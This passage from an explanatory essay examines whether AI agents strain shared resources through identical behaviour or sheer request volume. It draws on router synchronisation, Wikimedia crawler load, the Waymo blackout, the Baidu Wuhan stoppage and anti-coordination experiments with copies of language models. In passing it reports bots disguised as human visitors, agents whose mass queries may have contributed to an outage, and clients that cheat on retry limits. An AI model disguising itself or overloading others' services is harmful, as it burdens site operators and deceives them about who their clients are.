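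Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with timers of about two minutes and a processing time of 0.11 seconds per message. The routers started at random times, but within about a day all 20 were sending at essentially the same time. Their timers already varied at random by up to a tenth of a second either way, which was too little to keep them apart. To break up groups quickly, the variation had to be about ten times the processing time. Floyd and Jacobson suggest a simple rule that each router draw its wait at random from between half and one and a half times the normal period, which is more than enough variation.

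Routers switch abruptly from independent to synchronised behaviour, and adding a single router can cause the switch. Floyd and Jacobson calculated a threshold of nine routers when the variation was 0.11 seconds either way, though they caution that their analysis does not predict the exact number. A test with a handful of routers would have shown nothing wrong. This is good support, from outside AI, for the claim that tests on single agents can miss a danger that appears only in groups.

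Their evidence that synchronisation did harm in practice is weaker. In 1988 they saw routers at their own laboratory become fully synchronised within hours of a restart. In 1992 they found that connections from Berkeley to MIT lost packets every 90 seconds because routers in New England stopped forwarding traffic while processing large updates, but they had no direct evidence that synchronisation caused those losses.

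TCP connections can also become synchronised. When a gateway overflows, many connections lose packets at once, cut their windows together and then grow them together until the next overflow. Floyd and Jacobson note that a gateway can prevent this by choosing at random which packets to drop. Feedback from a full resource reduces demand, but it can also synchronise users because they all receive it at the same time. To be safe, a common rule therefore needs randomness as well as feedback, since randomness spreads demand out but doesn't reduce it.

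### The incentive to cheat

When a rule makes every client wait, a client can gain by breaking it. If 999 clients spread their retries over 20 seconds and one retries at once, that client gets through immediately instead of after ten seconds on average, with little effect on the others. If all 1,000 do the same, their retries arrive together again. Rescorla describes this choice in game theory terms, as cooperating or defecting. Amazon's engineers call retries "selfish" even in ordinary use, because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success.

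Jacobson did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He argued that the computers at each end can keep total traffic within capacity but cannot ensure that everyone gets a fair share, because only the gateways see all the traffic together. He planned for gateways to drop most of the packets of any machine that took more than its share, so that machines would no longer benefit from cheating.

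Cheating may be less of a problem when AI agents are identical. A company that runs 10,000 copies of an agent suffers the delays when they collide, so it has a reason to make them wait, and it can change them all with one update. This is why the Waymo cars puzzled Rescorla. Unlike internet senders, which have no shared view of the traffic, Waymo could see its whole fleet and could have limited how many cars used one turning place. Competing companies still have an incentive to cheat, because a fleet that retries faster than its rivals takes capacity from them.

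### Objections to a shared algorithm

The engineers' evidence concerns rules about when and how often to use a resource. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms that choose between options, mainly in hiring, and examine objections about exclusion, agency and information. They accept that planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure, but they do not think a quick comparison with farming shows the same is true of algorithms. Raghavan also helped prove that a better shared algorithm can leave firms with worse employees.

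According to the exclusion objection, if employers share one algorithm, anyone it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs). A shared algorithm may exclude different people than separate ones would, and if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would guarantee that a whole group went without jobs. Under other assumptions separate algorithms carry the greater risk, so Hedden and Raghavan find the objection unconvincing.

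This reply is about fairness and does not apply to load, because one server can receive every agent's requests, whereas one person cannot fill two jobs. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the difference in their discussion of film awards, where every jury could pick the same actor. They also concede that firms with the same ranking might pursue the same candidates and fail to hire, but they leave this congestion out of their models.

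They consider two opposite worries about agency: that a single algorithm leaves people no way to improve their chances, and that it gives them all the same system to game. They answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that the extra chances people get from many algorithms go mostly to those with the time and money to apply widely. An applicant facing many algorithms might also still game one firm's instead of becoming a better candidate. They conclude that agency gives no compelling reason to prefer one algorithm or many, though these arguments don't concern load.

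Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Firms with separate algorithms collectively know more about the candidates, and in simulations with 1,000 candidates they hired better people than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality. Firms with separate algorithms also explore more. If everyone picks whatever looks best on a shared record, an option that starts with a run of bad luck may never get another try. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, groups that keep separate records are more likely to identify the better of two options. This is somewhat relevant to load, because agents that always use server A will not find out that server B has become faster.

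So they still favour several algorithms, provided the single alternative is only about as good as each of them. If a single algorithm pools the information used by all the others, the advantage of using several mostly disappears. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged the separate estimates did best. They doubt that pooling is always practical, because collecting the judgment of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

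Pooling could make load problems worse, because a more accurate forecast of which server is emptiest would send all the agents there more reliably. Two of Hedden and Raghavan's smaller points are more useful here. They suggest that a shared algorithm could use randomisation or personalisation to recover some of the benefits of variety. They also expect that drug companies with the same list of promising compounds would not all pursue the top one, because only one company can patent it. In both cases the algorithm stays common but its users act differently, much as a server's clients do when jitter is added.

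## Is the cause sameness or sheer volume? Websites, public offices and robotaxis

Jitter and backoff spread requests over time, but they can't help a server that receives too many requests all day. On the third view, AI agents strain shared resources mainly through this kind of sustained overload. A program can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to read one page. Each request costs its sender almost nothing, while whoever runs the server pays to answer it. If volume is the cause, replacing a million identical agents with a million different ones would leave the server just as slow.

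The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, has published some of the best figures on this. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to crawlers, programs that fetch pages and files automatically, often to collect training data for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that took the most resources to serve. A year later, in *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026) still called the load from automated requests "unsustainable" and announced caps on how fast programs could send them. The Wikimedia Foundation's (2026) draft plan for 2026–27 called the increase in bot traffic unprecedented and did not expect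 it to pass.

Smaller sites have fewer servers to absorb such traffic. The Linux news site LWN reported in January 2025 that AI crawlers were slowing it down for every reader, much as a deliberate attack would, according to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects were also struggling, including SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code.

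Most of this evidence concerns crawlers, which are simpler than agents that carry out tasks for a user. It shows that automated traffic can strain a website, but an operator with a slow site may not know whether there were too many programs or whether they behaved too similarly.

### Four tests

The two causes should leave different patterns in an operator's records.

| Test | If volume is the cause | If sameness is the cause |
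|---|---|---|
| Peak demand compared with the average | The average is close to capacity, and peaks are only a little higher | The average is well below capacity, and peaks are far above it |
| Overlap in requests | Agents ask for many different things | Many agents ask for the same thing |
| Timing within the hour | Requests arrive evenly | Requests bunch on the hour or at another default time |
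| Response to a common trigger | Demand grows gradually as agents multiply | Demand jumps after a single event |

The first test, which follows from the variance formula, is how far peaks rise above the average. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, a peak of three standard deviations was 9% above the average if the agents were independent, but 90% above it if their correlation was 0.01. Adding agents shrinks the first figure but not the second, so in a large population, peaks far above the average suggest that the agents' behavior is correlated.

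An operator can also check whether a day's requests would have fit within the server's capacity if they had been spread evenly. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. If it received 7 million requests in a day, the average was 81 a second, so any overload came from timing. If it received 10 million, the average was 116 a second, and no change in timing could have prevented the overload.

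Neither calculation is proof. Human traffic also has peaks, because people sleep at night and react to news, so a peak is evidence about agents only if it is sharper than the human ones. Overlap is also harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because overlapping requests sometimes take less work to serve.

### Wikimedia's traffic

When several people request the same Wikipedia article, Wikimedia stores a copy, called a cache, in the data centre nearest to them and uses it to answer further requests. If nobody has requested an article recently, the request has to travel to a core data centre, which uses far more resources. Human readers mostly want the same few pages at any one time, while crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads.

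The published percentages allow a rough estimate of this difference's effect. Bots made 35% of page views and 65% of the most resource-intensive requests, and people made the rest. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely as a person's to cause a resource-intensive request. If bots had caused as few per page view as people did, the total number of these requests would have been nearly half lower. Requests for different pages strain these servers more than requests for the same page, which is the opposite of what one would expect if sameness were the cause.

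Crawlers may still be alike in collecting the same pages, but the extra load then comes from their failure to coordinate. If ten companies each copy the same million rarely read pages in ten different months, the core data centres have to serve ten million requests, because the cached copies will be gone by the time the next crawler arrives. If all ten crawlers fetched each page within the same hour, the core would serve about one million. Even within one large company, several teams may collect the same data because nobody there has an overview of the company's traffic, according to Petrillo and Müller in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*.

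The trigger test suggests that people set off a slowdown at Wikimedia. After the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many users also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues argue that the system should have coped and that steady crawler traffic had already used up much of the spare capacity.

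They attribute the overload to many people arriving at once on top of a high volume of bot traffic. Suppose a connection can carry 220 units, ordinary traffic is 100 and a news event adds another 100. The total of 200 is within capacity. If crawlers raise ordinary traffic to 150, the same event brings the total to 250 and overloads the connection, even though crawler traffic is no higher than usual that day. A similar rush of readers followed the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, and editors increased the load by constantly updating his article, since each change made the cached copies out of date.

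AI assistants that look things up could behave more like these readers than like crawlers. If millions of people ask assistants about the same death or election, the assistants will visit the same pages at the same time. The 2025 figures come mainly from bulk collection, so they are weak evidence of what happens when assistants respond to news.

Volume also depends on how easy it is to get data another way. HaeB, a member of the Wikipedia newspaper *The Signpost*'s team, pointed out in a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so companies that wanted the whole collection had to request files one by one. Mueller accepted that bulk downloads might help researchers, but replied that crawlers also collected material that Wikimedia already offered in bulk. She suggested that crawler operators prefer one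 tool that works on any website to a special tool for each. This is a kind of sameness, since they all use the same wasteful method, but it adds requests without making them arrive at the same time.

Wikimedia's public reports lack the data needed for the other two tests. They give neither the peak-to-average ratio for each kind of client nor a minute-by-minute breakdown that would show spikes on the hour, like those Amazon found on its own services. Clients are also hard to identify. Tweed puts the share of unidentified requests to Wikimedia's APIs at about 33%. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes how the foundation recorded a large increase in apparently human visits in May and June 2025, then discovered that much of it came from bots designed to look like people.

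A case from 2026 involves agents rather than ordinary crawlers. In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a free database of facts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that the requests may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service. During the outage, half of all outside queries timed out and six servers answered from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

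Although these agents all came from one company, the case doesn't favor either sameness or volume as the cause, because the timing of the queries and the work each one caused are unknown. The timing matters because 300,000 queries would average about seven a minute over a month, but 83 a second over one hour. Wikimedia itself says only that the agents may have contributed.

### Offices that cannot add staff quickly

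Volume is a more natural explanation when people have to respond to the submissions. Courts, scientific journals, agencies that handle public complaints and free software projects whose volunteers read bug reports can't quickly double the number of people doing this work. The effort of writing a submission used to limit how many they received. An agent can now write one in minutes, but reading it properly takes as long as before.

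If an office can read 120 submissions a day and agents raise the number it receives from 100 to 150, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 7,500 after a year of 250 working days. Random delays would not help, because the office has no quiet days on which to catch up. If the yearly total instead stays at 25,000 but agents with the same instructions file 5,000 submissions on one day, the others average 80 a day. That leaves room for 40 more a day, so the office needs about 125 working days to clear the backlog. The office ends up months behind in both cases, but staggered filing would help only in the second.

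Identical submissions may also be less work than varied ones. If 1,000 agents file the same complaint about a bus route, staff can answer them all with one decision, but they would have to read 1,000 different complaints separately. The saving is smaller if staff have to handle each submission before they can recognise it as a duplicate. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) notes that the city records three emergency calls about one stranded car as a single incident, but each call still takes up a dispatcher's time.

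An office that wants to know why it is overwhelmed therefore needs to record how many submissions it received, when they arrived, how many were near-copies and how long staff took to recognise the copies. The same applies to websites, whose capacity also depends on staff. Wikimedia's engineers, for example, constantly have to block crawlers to keep them from slowing the site for readers.

### The San Francisco blackout

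On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog built up, and some cars stood in traffic while they waited.

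Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFMTA acknowledges that the city's own records are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency. They list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Seven incidents involved public transport, and in one of them a vehicle arrived 41 minutes late.

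Waymo's remote workers were the first shared resource to overload. A company that runs driverless cars can normally employ far fewer remote workers than it has cars, because the cars need help at different times. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, an average of eight need it at once, and 17 workers would nearly always be enough. But if a blackout makes every car need help 20% of the time, about 160 need it at once, and 17 workers can't keep up. These numbers are invented, but the real blackout had the same role as the shared signal in the variance calculation.

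A car waiting for an answer sends no further requests about that junction, so the backlog cannot grow without limit as it could on a public website. But the waiting cars blocked the road for other traffic and for one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays worse than a shortage of workers alone would. A quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless car.

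The overload also reached Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars, according to a summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The dispatchers were already busy, with about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Most of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but a common trigger had led people, like the cars, to seek help at the same time.

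### What the tests say about the blackout

The blackout looks like a case of sameness on the trigger test, but the timing is more complicated than Waymo's phrase suggests. Some signals were dark by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Requests began to rise sharply only at about 5 p.m. The sun had set just before then, and darkness may have made more junctions hard to judge, though Waymo does not give this as a reason. City records suggest that problems began earlier. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and dispatchers were calling the hotline by about 3 p.m.

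A rough calculation suggests that total volume was not the main problem. If all 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer and the requests had arrived steadily over 11 hours, about 11 workers could have handled them. At five times that rate, Waymo would have needed about 53. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and the calculation ignores cars that needed help for other reasons. A proper test would compare the requests each minute with the number of workers on duty. Waymo has not published the rate of requests, and it treats detailed records of where its cars stopped and for how long as confidential.

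The cars all sent the same question, but this overlap didn't save work as it does in Wikimedia's caches. In principle, one answer about the blackout could have served every car in the area. Waymo later built something similar, a way to mark a whole region as being without power. Spikes on the hour have no obvious relevance here, since the requests followed a power cut rather than a schedule.

Some experts put more weight on capacity. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". On this view, Waymo should have had more workers available or fewer cars on the road. Waymo did not withdraw the service until 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

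Koopman's point is compatible with sameness also being important. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when it first put cars on the road, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. Size mattered, because a fleet of 20 cars with the same rule would have needed only a few answers at once. But 829 cars with unrelated problems on different days would not have created this backlog. It formed because many cars met the same conditions under the same policy and relied on the same group of workers for answers.

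A communications failure is another possible explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. If cars could not reach the remote workers, they might have stopped even with plenty of workers free. Smith raised this possibility before Waymo published an account attributing the delays to the number of requests. Lost connections may have added to the delays, but even then the cars all depended on the same service and followed the same rule when they lost it.

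### One update for every car

Waymo's response shows why a policy shared by all copies can also be useful. The company announced a fleet-wide update that tells cars about local power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let staff react sooner. Waymo can change the behaviour of all its cars at once, which would be impossible with San Francisco's human drivers. If the cars had belonged to ten companies with different systems, the jam might have been smaller, but each company would have had to find and fix its own faults.

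This advantage depends on the update being right, since a mistake in it would also reach every car. The next event might also not be a blackout. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* On 4 July that year, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That case is weaker evidence that sameness is the cause, because the crowd would have jammed the roads without any Waymo cars, and it is unclear whether a mixed fleet would have fared better.

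A stoppage in Wuhan, China, fits the sameness explanation more closely. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Total volume can hardly explain the disruption. If 100 cars each broke down once in a year, on unrelated days, there would be about two breakdowns a week and few people would notice. Here they all broke down on the same evening, some on major ring roads.

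凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's central computers and each followed a safety rule that required it to stop where it was. The rule may be sensible for one car with a bad connection, but it blocks the roads when every car loses its connection at once. This explanation remains a press account. Baidu had still not published a specific cause when it quietly resumed rides in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

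If this account is correct, two kinds of sameness contributed to the stoppage. The cars depended on the same central service, and they responded to its loss in the same way. Different driving policies would have helped only if some had let cars pull over or finish a trip without the service. A draft of a compulsory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require driverless cars to handle poor communications or a failure of remote assistance using their own systems. Every car would follow the same rule but apply it to the road in front of it, so fewer would stop in traffic.

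### Outages that only coincide

Failures that happen close together can have separate causes. In one week of November 2026, Americans had trouble with air travel, Microsoft's email and JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and many people online blamed AI agents. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the outages were probably unconnected. Chase blamed a bug in its own software. Microsoft cited an old bug, more traffic than usual and less server capacity than usual. Its servers were overwhelmed as they tried to recover. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had stopped flights across the country, said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment.

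High demand played a part in at least two of these failures, but none of the explanations attributes it to AI agents. Some experts thought AI might have contributed indirectly, by helping software change faster than people could check it. That would mean reviewers had too much work, rather than that agents had overloaded a server. The number of outages was also less unusual than it seemed. Downdetector, a website that collects reports of service problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year, but it counted three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

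## Do copies of a language model choose differently when it pays to differ?

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan followed rules that suited a single car, and nothing rewarded one car for acting differently from the others. Copies of a language model may be more flexible, because a model can reason about what other agents will do. Researchers have tested this with anti-coordination games, in which each player does better by choosing differently from the others.

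### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known game of this kind in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Suppose 100 people would like to go to the bar every Thursday, but the evening is fun only if at most 60 turn up. They all decide at the same time, without talking to one another.

No deterministic rule solves this problem if everyone follows it and has the same information, because they all make the same choice. Either all 100 go and the bar is too crowded, or nobody goes and it is empty. A better forecast doesn't help, because everyone would go if it predicted a quiet evening and stay at home if it predicted a crowd, making it wrong either way.

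People with different habits can do better. If 60 regulars always go and the other 40 never do, nobody gains by switching. But if everyone follows the same rule, it can produce this arrangement only by using a fact that differs from person to person, such as a membership number. Without such a fact, each person must decide at random. If everyone goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60, but the bar is too crowded on about 46% of Thursdays. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces this to about 2%, but leaves ten places empty on an average night.

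### Answers that nobody else will give

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. Each question had three versions. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second offered a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and the third offered a reward for giving a different answer. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward. Each model answered every version of every question 50 times. The table gives the agreement rate, which is the chance that two players gave the same answer.

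| Players | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first column primary monoculture, because the players had no reason to agree or disagree. They use strategic monoculture to mean the way agents adjust their similarity when incentives change. Copies matched more often when rewarded for matching and less than half as often when rewarded for differing. But they started from such a high level that they still agreed almost seven times as often as people did.

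If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, two copies with the same prompt agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². An agreement rate of 27% is equivalent to both copies choosing evenly among fewer than four answers, and a rate of 4% to choosing evenly among 25. A copy that chose evenly among n options would differ from its partner with probability at least (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner did.

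Results varied widely between models. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B made the same choice 93% of the time when differing was rewarded, about as often as when nothing was at stake. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 11%. The ten models that reason step by step before answering averaged 17%, and the other six averaged 44%. Reasoning seems to help copies choose differently, although the two groups also differ in other ways. Even copies of DeepSeek-R1 made the same choice nearly three times as often as people did.

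When Ballestero and colleagues asked for lists of 100 answers, most models came close to that number, so the models had enough answers to choose from. They also interpreted the task correctly, since in their written reasoning they mostly favoured obscure answers when differing was rewarded. But copies that avoid the obvious answer for the same reason often arrive at the same alternative. The models most often named pizza when asked for any food, and sushi when differing was rewarded.

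Telling models to randomise reduced agreement but left it above chance. Copies told to list their options and then choose one at random agreed 12% of the time. Truly random choices from identical lists would have agreed about 2% of the time, averaged over the 12 questions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but not to the human level. Assigning the models the age, occupation and other traits of real participants did not bring agreement down to the human level either.

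The people in this experiment had different backgrounds, which alone would make their answers differ, so they were not necessarily better at randomising. The low agreement between different models fits the same explanation. Two copies of a model have no such differences and had to find a way to answer differently using the same prompt.

### Copies that know they face copies

When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, the models wrote more about randomising, but agreement fell by only two percentage points. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same information to all 13 models they tested, in about 53,000 one-round games without communication.

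They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the simplest anti-coordination game, two players choose between two options and earn something only if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they differ half the time, and that result scores 0. Always differing scores 1, never differing scores −1, and differing a quarter of the time scores −0.5.

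Anti-coordination games, in which players gain by choosing differently, were the hardest for the smaller models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of them, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, though they did well in games that rewarded cooperation or matching. Knowing that they faced a copy did not help these models choose differently from it. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, with Luna scoring at least 0.86.

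A score that high cannot come from randomising alone. If two copies have identical prompts and each picks the first option with probability x, they differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half, so their average score in the simple game cannot exceed 0. Something must have distinguished Luna's two copies. It was most likely a player number, since Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as "Players 1 and 2". A copy given its number can follow the rule that player 1 takes the first option and player 2 the second. However, in their discussion, Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failures to the lack of a player number. If the prompts did include one, those models failed to use it.

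The researchers did not run the commercial models in larger groups because of the cost, so it is unknown whether the models' success in pairs would carry over. In games with four to six players, where everyone earned less as the load on a resource grew, eight of the 11 smaller models did worse than the equilibrium. Two others scored about 0.5 with two options but slightly below 0 with three.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) offers a theory of how copies should choose, in which each pair of agents has a similarity between 0 and 1. This is the chance that if one agent changes its strategy, the other changes in the same way. The theory reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium when the similarity is 0. When it is 1, the agents must play whichever strategy is best if everyone uses it. Language models reach a similarity of 1 only if they share the same underlying model, numerical precision,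 surrounding software and prompt. In the El Farol problem, the best strategy for such exact copies is a random one, since any deterministic strategy leads them all to make the same choice.

### Repeated rounds with a limited resource

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four agents play the El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents were told the size of their group, the capacity and the attendance in recent rounds, but not that the other players were language models. With four agents and capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models such as GPT-3.5.

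Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that each ask with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. Four such agents with capacity for two would cause overload in 31.25% of rounds, and three with capacity for one would do so in 25.9%. Groups of three whose prompts described every agent as cautious were close to that baseline, with overload in 25% of rounds. The rate was 81% when the prompts told agents to expect recent attendance to continue, and 70% when they told agents to do the opposite of what most people would do.

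This baseline is a reasonable standard for the owner of the resource, but the agents had a different goal. Each agent was prompted to win as many rounds as possible, and it won a round by asking when there was room or by staying out when the resource overloaded. If each of the four agents asks with probability p, asking wins when at most one of the other three asks, which has probability 1 − 3p² + 2p³. Staying out wins only when all three others ask, which has probability p³. An agent is indifferent between the two when 1 − 3p² + p³ = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.65 and overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the resource about as often as these independent, self-interested players would, so their result is weak evidence that similar reasoning caused the overloads.

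If the same four agents knew they were exact copies, their best shared strategy would be for each to ask with probability one half. Overload would fall to 31%, and each agent would win 31% of rounds instead of 28%. Both the agents and the owner of the resource would therefore benefit if the agents recognised one another as copies, even if the agents could only toss coins.

The larger models' overload rate of 72.5% is above even the self-interested level, but it does not establish that more capable models are worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in personality prompts and in the method of adding randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. Most of the models are several generations old. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. They placed 19 of 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a cluster whose members contributed to overload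 in only 21% of rounds on average. If a group of four overloads a resource for two in 72.5% of rounds, its members must contribute in at least 54% of rounds on average, because every overload involves at least three of them. Both figures can be right only if they come largely from different runs.

### One identifier for four copies

Newer models fail in a more specific way. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had each copy in a group of four decide once whether to take part, in a task based on the El Farol problem. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f was the fraction that took part and q was a target of one third. The prompt stated this goal but did not ask for random choices or give the size of the group. Most versions also included an identifier, a long string like those software uses to label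 records, with no instruction to use it.

Two benchmarks help in interpreting the results. If four copies each take part independently with probability one third, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or about 0.056. If all four always make the same choice and take part a third of the time, the average loss is 1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)², or about 0.222. Average participation is the same in both cases.

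Several models turned the identifier into a decision by what Ezaki and colleagues call a threshold rule. They read the identifier as a fraction of the largest possible one and took part if the result was below one third. One sample identifier begins with b482. Its digits are hexadecimal, running from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, so b stands for 11. The fraction is therefore about 11/16 + 4/256 + …, or 0.705, and a model following the rule stays out. Another sample begins with 382e and comes to about 0.219, so the model takes part. In a preliminary test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models took part in 88% to 94% of cases where the identifier lay in the lowest third of the range, and in at most 9% of the others.

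For a single agent, this is a clever solution. A random identifier falls in the lowest third a third of the time, so the agent takes part about as often as it should. What happens in a group depends on who else has the same identifier. These are the results for GPT-6 Sol, from 64 groups in each condition:

| What each copy received | Copies taking part | Groups in which all four agreed | Average loss |
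|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 39% | 0.067 |
| Its own random identifier | 36% | 13% | 0.041 |
| The same random identifier as the others | 36% | 91% | 0.211 |
| Its own identifier, starting with a common time stamp | 95% | 78% | 0.385 |
| Its own random number | 33% | 20% | 0.051 |

With private identifiers, the copies did about as well as independent draws. With a shared identifier, all four copies agreed in 91% of groups, compared with the 19% expected if they had chosen independently at the same rate. Their loss was almost as high as if they had always acted together, and nearly twice the 0.111 they would have lost by never taking part. The correlation between copies in the variance formula was about 0.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved similarly, with all copies agreeing in 88% of groups. The effect was weaker for GPT-6 Luna, whose copies all agreed in 33%.

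Identical prompts alone do not explain GPT-6 Sol's result, because its copies also had identical prompts when they received no identifier. They then agreed in 39% of groups, only slightly more than the 33% expected from independent choices. Adding one irrelevant line to the prompt more than tripled their loss. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the model largely ignored identifiers. Reasoning seemed to help copies differ in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, but here it led each copy to the same source of apparent randomness, and so to the same choice.

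Time-stamped identifiers caused a separate problem. In a common format called UUIDv7, an identifier starts with its creation time, counted in milliseconds since 1970, and ends in mostly random digits. Identifiers created in the same millisecond differ, but they share their first digits, which matter most for the threshold rule. In September 2026, new identifiers were about 1/157 of the way through the range, and they will stay below one third for nearly 3,000 years. Under the rule, almost every copy was therefore supposed to take part. This is a bias in the average rather than a correlation, and it accounted for 97% of GPT-6 Sol's loss in this condition.

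An operator could discover the bias by testing one copy many times with current identifiers, since it would take part 95% of the time instead of 33%. The same test would not reveal the danger of a shared identifier, because the participation rate would be 36%, which is close to 33%. To detect that danger, the operator would have to give the model the same identifier twice and see whether the answer repeats. GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer in 92% of such cases. Ezaki and colleagues used single-agent measurements like these to predict the group losses from shared and time-stamped identifiers, and the predictions were close. This is further evidence that tests on a single agent can reveal the harm, at least for one-off decisions.

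The predictions failed in other cases. Nearly all copies were expected to take part when their identifiers were the numbers 1 to 4, because these are tiny compared with a normal identifier. Instead, GPT-6 Sol's copies 1, 2, 3 and 4 took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively. Changing the identifier's label from "agent_id" to "record_id" also weakened the effect of sharing, although 59% of GPT-6 Sol's groups were still unanimous. The threshold rule therefore depends on the wording of the prompt. The experiment also covered only one-off decisions in groups of four.

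### What copies need in order to differ

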